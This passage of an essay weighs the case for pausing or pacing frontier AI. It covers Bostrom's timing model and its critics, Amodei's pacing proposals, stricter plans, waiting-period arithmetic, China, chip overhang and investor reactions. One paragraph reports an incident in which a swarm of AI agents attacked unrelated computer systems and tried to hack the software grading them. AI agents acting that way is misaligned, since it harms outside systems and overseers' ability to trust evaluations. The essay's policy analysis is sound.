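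The philosopher David Thorstad objected to Aschenbrenner's 2020 version because it made consumption the source of the danger. *Summary: High risk, low reward* explains his view that technology is the more plausible source, in which case people who are willing to consume less as they get richer might not become safer. The later versions largely answer this objection by making risk depend directly on technology, but they still rely on people recognizing the danger in time. *The Economics of p(doom)* points out that an AI might lock in its values before anyone realizes how much risk economic growth is creating, and that people might then be unable to buy more safety.

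### People who are not yet born

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) criticizes Bostrom's focus on people alive today. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leave future generations for later work. Häggström fears that policymakers will treat the results as advice, even though Bostrom says they don't imply any particular policy.

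Bostrom states the limitation clearly in his title and introduction, but it greatly affects the answer. If the main goal is for humanity to have a long future, individual deaths during a delay matter much less than the chance of extinction. The yearly risk that something other than AI destroys humanity should then replace the 2.5% death rate in the worked example. Damon Binder proposed a model of this kind in 2021.

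If the yearly risk is 0.1%, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, and a successful launch would remove it, waiting is worthwhile until the risk from AI falls to 0.001/(0.001 + 0.1), or about 1%. If the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, it reaches that level after about 37 years, roughly four times as long as in the original example.

A supporter of Bostrom's approach can reply that analyzing existing people's interests is useful because most governments give little weight to people who will live centuries from now. This is a good reason to do the calculation, but not to treat its result as the best date overall.

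### Consent

Nobody can accept the risk of extinction on behalf of everyone else in the way a patient can accept a risky operation. Häggström argues that launching superintelligence should require the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban.

Häggström also doubts that Bostrom's model captures what people want. It mostly counts the length and quality of each person's own life, while many people care about their country, their descendants or the survival of humanity. He expects that most people would reject even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom does consider concern for relatives and friends, but suggests that it roughly cancels out because the young and the old care about each other. Concern for people who don't exist yet can't cancel out in this way, since they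 would all come later.

The best reply is that delay also affects people without their consent. Someone dying of cancer may want to take the risk but has no power to do so. The two cases still aren't equal, because waiting keeps the option of launching later, while a failed launch can't be undone. A majority vote also wouldn't settle how to protect a minority, whether its members are dying patients or people who don't want to take the risk.

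### Longer lives without superintelligence

Bostrom's case for haste is strongest if superintelligence is the only way to defeat aging. But other medical research, or AI that is less capable and easier to control, might also extend life. If better medicine cut the yearly death rate from 2.5% to 0.5%, people in the worked example should wait until the AI risk was below 5%, which would take about 22 years instead of nine.

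People can benefit from such a breakthrough before it arrives. Bostrom considers a case in which people are confident that deaths from aging will fall by 90% within five years. About as many people would then die during a 50-year wait for AI as would die in less than ten years at today's death rate (5 + 45 × 0.1 = 9.5).

In a more extreme version, death rates fall to those of healthy 20-year-olds as soon as AGI exists. If AGI is available now at a starting risk of 50%, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 years with a discount rate of 3%, and to 14.9 years with a rate of 1.5%. The best pause is still finite because Bostrom assumes that life after superintelligence would also be better and that people would rather have it sooner.

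Bostrom doubts that such a large fall in deaths will come quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then years to reach most people. This is a fair objection to counting on a cure within five years, but a less convincing one to waiting several decades for medical progress, especially if AI speeds up the research.

### Whether waiting makes AI safer

In these models the risk falls at a rate the modeler chooses, but in reality it falls only if people find better ways to make AI safe. Houlden acknowledges that a pause is unlikely to achieve much without investment in safety research. A pause could even slow that research if companies lost revenue and cut their safety teams, or if researchers could no longer study newer models.

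How long to wait depends heavily on how fast the risk falls. If the risk in the worked example falls by 5% a year instead of 10%, waiting is worthwhile until it reaches 33%, which takes about eight years. If it falls by 2.5% a year, waiting is worthwhile only while the risk is above 50%. The example starts at 50%, so people interested only in their own life expectancy should launch at once. Nobody has measured the real rate, and the risk could rise if dangerous new methods spread faster than safety improves.

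People can make risk fall faster through what they do during a pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models a 12-month pause in which a developer moves its research compute to safety work, and safety knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast as usual. As an illustration, if ordinary work would cut a 50% risk to 45% in a year, the faster work would cut it to about 40%. Half of that reduction would come from moving the compute, and a pause that left the compute idle could lose the entire reduction.

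## Proposals to slow AI development and the objections to them

Calls to pause or slow AI development go back to at least 2023. In 2026, some came from inside the leading AI companies, and a few proposals included numbers.

In July, 1,224 employees of companies that build the most advanced AI models signed a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for limiting the pace of automated AI research. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted preparation rather than a change of pace now. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they reason that no company or country can slow AI development alone.

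Governments had already held back particular models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. Such orders affect who can use a finished model but don't limit how fast a lab builds the next one.

### Amodei's two essays

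In June, Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to airplanes and called for mandatory testing, with government power to block a release. He thought stricter measures might become necessary later. By September he wanted companies to slow down, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was an alarming incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the software that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

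He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to show the behavior that worries researchers now. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that an extra year or two today could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators inside each lab, common limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

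Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned this into an outline for legislation on November 30. It has five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block both releases and internal use.
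3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
4. Companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a much stronger model to improve future ones.
5. The government blocks models that pass certain capability levels without matching gains in safety and security.

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait, during which it can use a new model for safety work but not to make later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026) reports that Amodei calls these steps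 experiments, not permanent commitments.

### Stricter plans

The AI Futures Project wants much more. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four options in August:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers
- minimum shares of compute for particular uses, such as 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research that companies have to publish
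- a rule that companies can use a model for AI research only if it finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine
- a limit on risk, such as less than a 1% existential risk per month, with outside assessors to judge it

The second option would leave at most 5% of a company's compute for everything else, including ordinary research on better models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about half of its compute on research in 2025. The rule would cut that share to a tenth of its 2025 level or less, unless the work counted as safety research.

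The group thinks the fourth option would be ideal if regulators could do it well, because companies could go faster whenever they had good evidence of safety. But nobody can measure a 1% monthly risk of extinction, whereas auditors can at least check how a company uses its chips.

In December, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) recommended pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

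The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, could support several of these ideas in Congress. Jacobs's office describes it as a floor that states can build on (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office, could impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to frontier models, and could require a set level of human oversight. Hashim, Irwin and Ford conclude in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the office could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

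The draft doesn't say what the bounds would be, and most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would begin in mid-2028, but the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The government could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous models almost immediately, but each order would stop a single model without setting a pace for AI development as a whole.

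### What a waiting period would do

If a lab takes 120 days to develop each generation of models, and can't start on the next until it is allowed to use the latest, a 60-day wait lengthens each generation to 180 days and cuts the pace by a third. A 90-day wait lengthens it to 210 days and cuts the pace by 43%.

The real effect would be smaller, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. If the new model makes research s times as fast as the old one does, a wait of W days costs the lab

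W × (1 − 1/s)

days per generation. If research goes twice as fast with the new model, a 60-day wait costs 30 days, and the pace falls by a fifth. If it goes only 20% faster, the wait costs 10 days and the pace falls by 8%. So the rule would do little while models improve in small steps and much more if each one were a big leap. That is roughly what Amodei wants from it, since he compares the wait to the control rods in a nuclear reactor.

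The wait would also set a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. If a model must be 60 days old before it can help build its successor, the loop can run at most about six times a year, however good the models get.

Two analyses use the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long this would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI): one by Lifland, and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

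| Wait | Cut in pace by simple arithmetic | Delay until AI does all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 10% | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | 33% to 43% | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The last three columns aren't independent evidence, because they all depend on the same group's modeling. Lifland also warns that the estimates are very uncertain, and that his figures for the longer wait assume the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A rule that covered only models with "significantly greater capabilities" would give companies an incentive to improve their models in steps too small for the rule to cover.

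A wait doesn't limit the growth of compute. New AI computing capacity has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If training compute grew at that rate and methods didn't improve, the slope that Cunningham and colleagues found implies that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index would still rise about six points a year, roughly two fifths of the recent pace. Companies could also hire more researchers and run more experiments during the wait. The fifth principle or the SAFE AI Act's limits on inputs could cover compute, but nobody has yet proposed a number for either.

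### Rivals at home

Each lab has a reason to keep going even if all of them would prefer to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, a standard example from game theory. In the invented scores below, a higher number means a better outcome for that lab.

| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A slows | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
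| Lab A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A and B each gain a point by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 2 points each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed. A two-point penalty for racing would make slowing the better choice for each of them.

This example is an argument for a law instead of a promise, and it shows why labs can't simply sign an agreement among themselves. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. But the example may be too pessimistic. If A's managers think their own racing could kill them, they might prefer to slow down as long as B does too. The labs would then mainly need a way to check on each other, which embedded evaluators could provide.

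### China

American law can't slow Chinese labs. Parekh reports that Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. If Chinese labs kept their present pace, a 126-day delay would use up roughly a third to two thirds of that lead.

The loss could be smaller, because Chinese companies learn from American ones. Lifland and colleagues argue that if American labs slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and worse methods to steal. *America First* suggests something similar about open models from the rest of the world, but calls it speculation. The argument is plausible for labs that depend heavily on copying, but it would fail for any lab that could lead by itself, and nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from copying and how much from its own work.

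China also has far fewer good chips. The Decoder cites an analysis from an Anthropic policy paper that estimates Huawei's total computing capacity at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Even so, Chinese labs remain close to the frontier, partly by using smuggled chips and data centers abroad. Amodei wants tighter export controls alongside pacing. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

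Others doubt that a close race is a reason to race. LawAI argues that the closer two countries are in a race for a powerful military technology, the more sense a truce makes, because both would get the technology at about the same time and neither could dominate the other. A truce works only if each country can tell whether the other is cheating. Export controls also make a truce harder to reach, since China has little reason to accept one that would lock in its disadvantage in chips.

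The United States and China have at least begun talks. Before a dialogue between them in September, the Center for American Progress urged both sides to discuss ways to moderate the speed of AI development. The White House has since agreed with China on a hotline for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomes, but this falls far short of a shared limit on the speed of development.

The objection about China is therefore weak against a delay of a few months, but it is strong against a long pause by the United States alone, as Lifland accepts. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so he wants an international deal, while Amodei relies mostly on domestic rules.

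### Chips that pile up

According to the overhang argument, a pause on training stronger models could make AI more dangerous by causing a sudden jump in progress when it ended. Factories would keep making chips during the pause, and developers would then use all the new chips at once.

If compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, developers would have about six times as much after a two-year pause. By the same formula as before, the first large training run afterwards would gain about 12 index points, nearly a year of recent progress in one step. AI would be no more capable than it would have been without the pause, but people would have had no chance to find and fix problems along the way. The same jump could happen before the pause was due to end if one country abandoned the agreement.

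The overhang argument assumes that companies keep buying chips they can't use for training. But Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Fortune that if progress slows, the big cloud companies will "just all stop building data centers" and rely on the ones they have. This would shrink the overhang but not remove it, because the existing chips would remain and people would keep developing better methods that they couldn't try at full scale.

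How much piles up also depends on the kind of slowdown. During a 60-day wait, compute grows by only about 16%, worth one index point, and labs can keep training. A limit on the yearly growth of capabilities would allow progress to continue gradually. The argument is a good reason to plan the end of a pause before starting it, and to limit chip production during a long one, but it is a weak objection to the waiting period.

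### Rules that favor the leaders

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the companies it should control. Rules can help big companies even when the regulator is honest. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million would spend half.

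Amodei's plan would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so it would not burden startups. He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally ask for the opposite. The 60-day waiting period would disadvantage the leading company most, because a rival two months behind could spend it catching up, as the analyst Dan Ives expects other developers to do if OpenAI and Anthropic slow down.

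Still, critics have reason to be suspicious of Anthropic's intentions. In October, Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the existing FRONTIER Act proposal and argued that it might make it legally harder to prevent dangerous releases. Six weeks later, Amodei asked for more than the draft had. The bill that Anthropic lobbies for in 2027 will be better evidence of its intentions than the leaked draft or Amodei's essay.

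### Letting companies police themselves

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that it comes second to his commercial ambitions. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown, and it didn't delay the sale.

Karpf's best argument is about the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the law requires banks to accept those supervisors, while a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also send them away. Pay is a problem too. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and an evaluator who does similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one. If the evaluators earn as much as the staff, Karpf fears the money will come from people who have invested in Anthropic.

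The evidence so far on METR's independence from Anthropic is mixed. METR criticized the company's staff survey and reported that AI progress there had roughly doubled in speed, which an evaluator under the company's influence might have played down. But Anthropic decided which evidence to redact.

These objections to voluntary pacing strengthen the case for a law. In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition asked the Senate to have the government, not the companies, set binding standards, with mandatory independent audits. Amodei now makes much the same argument, warning that nobody should trust big tech companies to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The SAFE AI Act would use government evaluators, which addresses Karpf's objection about legal force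 but not the one about pay, because government salaries are even further below Anthropic's.

### Too little time

Gould and Bostock compare Amodei's two essays. In September he wanted an extra year or two, but in November he proposed a wait that they calculate would gain about four months. At that ratio, gaining a year would require a wait of nearly six months. The nine-month rule that Lifland and colleagues suggested in August would better match Amodei's goal and the 1.3-year pause in one of Bostrom's scenarios.

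Anthropic's voluntary steps would delay dangerous capabilities much less. Lifland estimates that the six-week delay in pretraining postpones them by only two or three days because other research continues, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog at 90 kilometers an hour near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He had read Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow to 50, but after the second he thinks the proposed speed is closer to 85. He says the driver needs to stop.

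Amodei can answer that 60 to 90 days is only a starting point, that an agency could extend it substantially, and that his proposal includes four other principles. Lifland himself calls the waiting period a good first step and thinks the 14-day version is useful practice. Politics also limits which proposals can pass. President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, although Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. But if Lifland is right that safety needs many years, a plan that gains four months doesn't solve the problem, even if it is easy to pass. The underlying disagreement is about how hard it is to make superintelligent AI safe, which can't be settled by modeling waiting periods.

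### What investors reward

AI companies generally have a financial reason to move quickly. A company that has borrowed to build data centers has to pay interest whether or not its next model is ready. Wachter and Wachter assume that each dollar of AI equipment has to bring in about 40 cents a year. At that rate, leaving $10 billion of equipment idle for six weeks would cost around $460 million. Plans to slow development that let companies keep serving customers have a practical advantage, because the equipment can keep earning money.

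Shareholders also add pressure. The Straits Times links the gap between Anthropic's 14 days and Amodei's 60 to 90 days to investors' demands for new models. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 in November, and they had dipped below that price the week before Amodei announced the wait. They rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that a short wait frightened investors.

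The September call had a larger effect. On September 14, the first trading day after Amodei's essay, chip stocks fell sharply while several companies that buy the chips gained, according to *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026), published in Fortune that morning. The table adds closing prices from *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (The News International, 2026) and Asian prices from *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (凤凰网, 2026), which cites CNBC.

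| Company | Role in AI | Change on September 14 |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Large investor in OpenAI | Down 10% |
| SK Hynix | Memory chips | Down more than 6% at the close |
| AMD | AI chips | Down 4% at the close |
| Nvidia | AI chips | Down 3.3% at the close |
| Amazon | Buys chips, rents out computing | Down about 1.6% in the morning |
| Meta | Buys chips, builds models | Up about 1.4% in the morning |
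| Microsoft | Buys chips, rents out computing | Up 1.6% in the morning |
| Alphabet | Buys chips, builds models | Up almost 2% in the morning |

Other news that day also hurt stocks. Oil passed $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds reached 5%, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates. But Luria's prediction more easily explains why Nvidia fell while Microsoft rose, since the big buyers would keep more cash if they stopped building. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan about $730 billion of capital spending this year, and their combined free cash flow over the latest twelve months was $62 billion. If they cut spending by a tenth and lost no revenue, their free cash flow would more than double.

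A slowdown would divide the industry. Nvidia depends on its customers' spending, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued at a conference that week against slowing down, saying "Run as fast as you can," according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). The cloud companies might accept a limit that applied to all of them, but they have already signed contracts for future equipment and data centers. Luria doubted that a real slowdown was under way, because no lab had announced a halt to training.

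### Where limits could take hold

The size of the investment also makes AI easier to control. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and their supply depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML supplies essential machines. The chips then go into data centers that use as much power as a city and are hard to hide. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing capacity, so a government could ask a few cloud companies how much each customer uses. Local votes against data centers can also slow construction, but they don't make the research safer.

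Inspectors would have more trouble finding out what the chips are doing. From outside, a data center used to answer customers' questions may look much like one used to run AI systems that do research, so the proposals depend on people inside the companies. Chips also reach places they aren't supposed to go. In early December, members of Congress questioned Huang about Nvidia chips reaching China through a company called Megaspeed, and he said he hadn't known about it.

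Better methods gradually weaken any limit based on chips. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 10²⁵ in two years, and many more companies will be able to afford it. A regulator trying to hold capabilities steady would have to cut the compute limit by two-thirds every year and monitor more companies each time.
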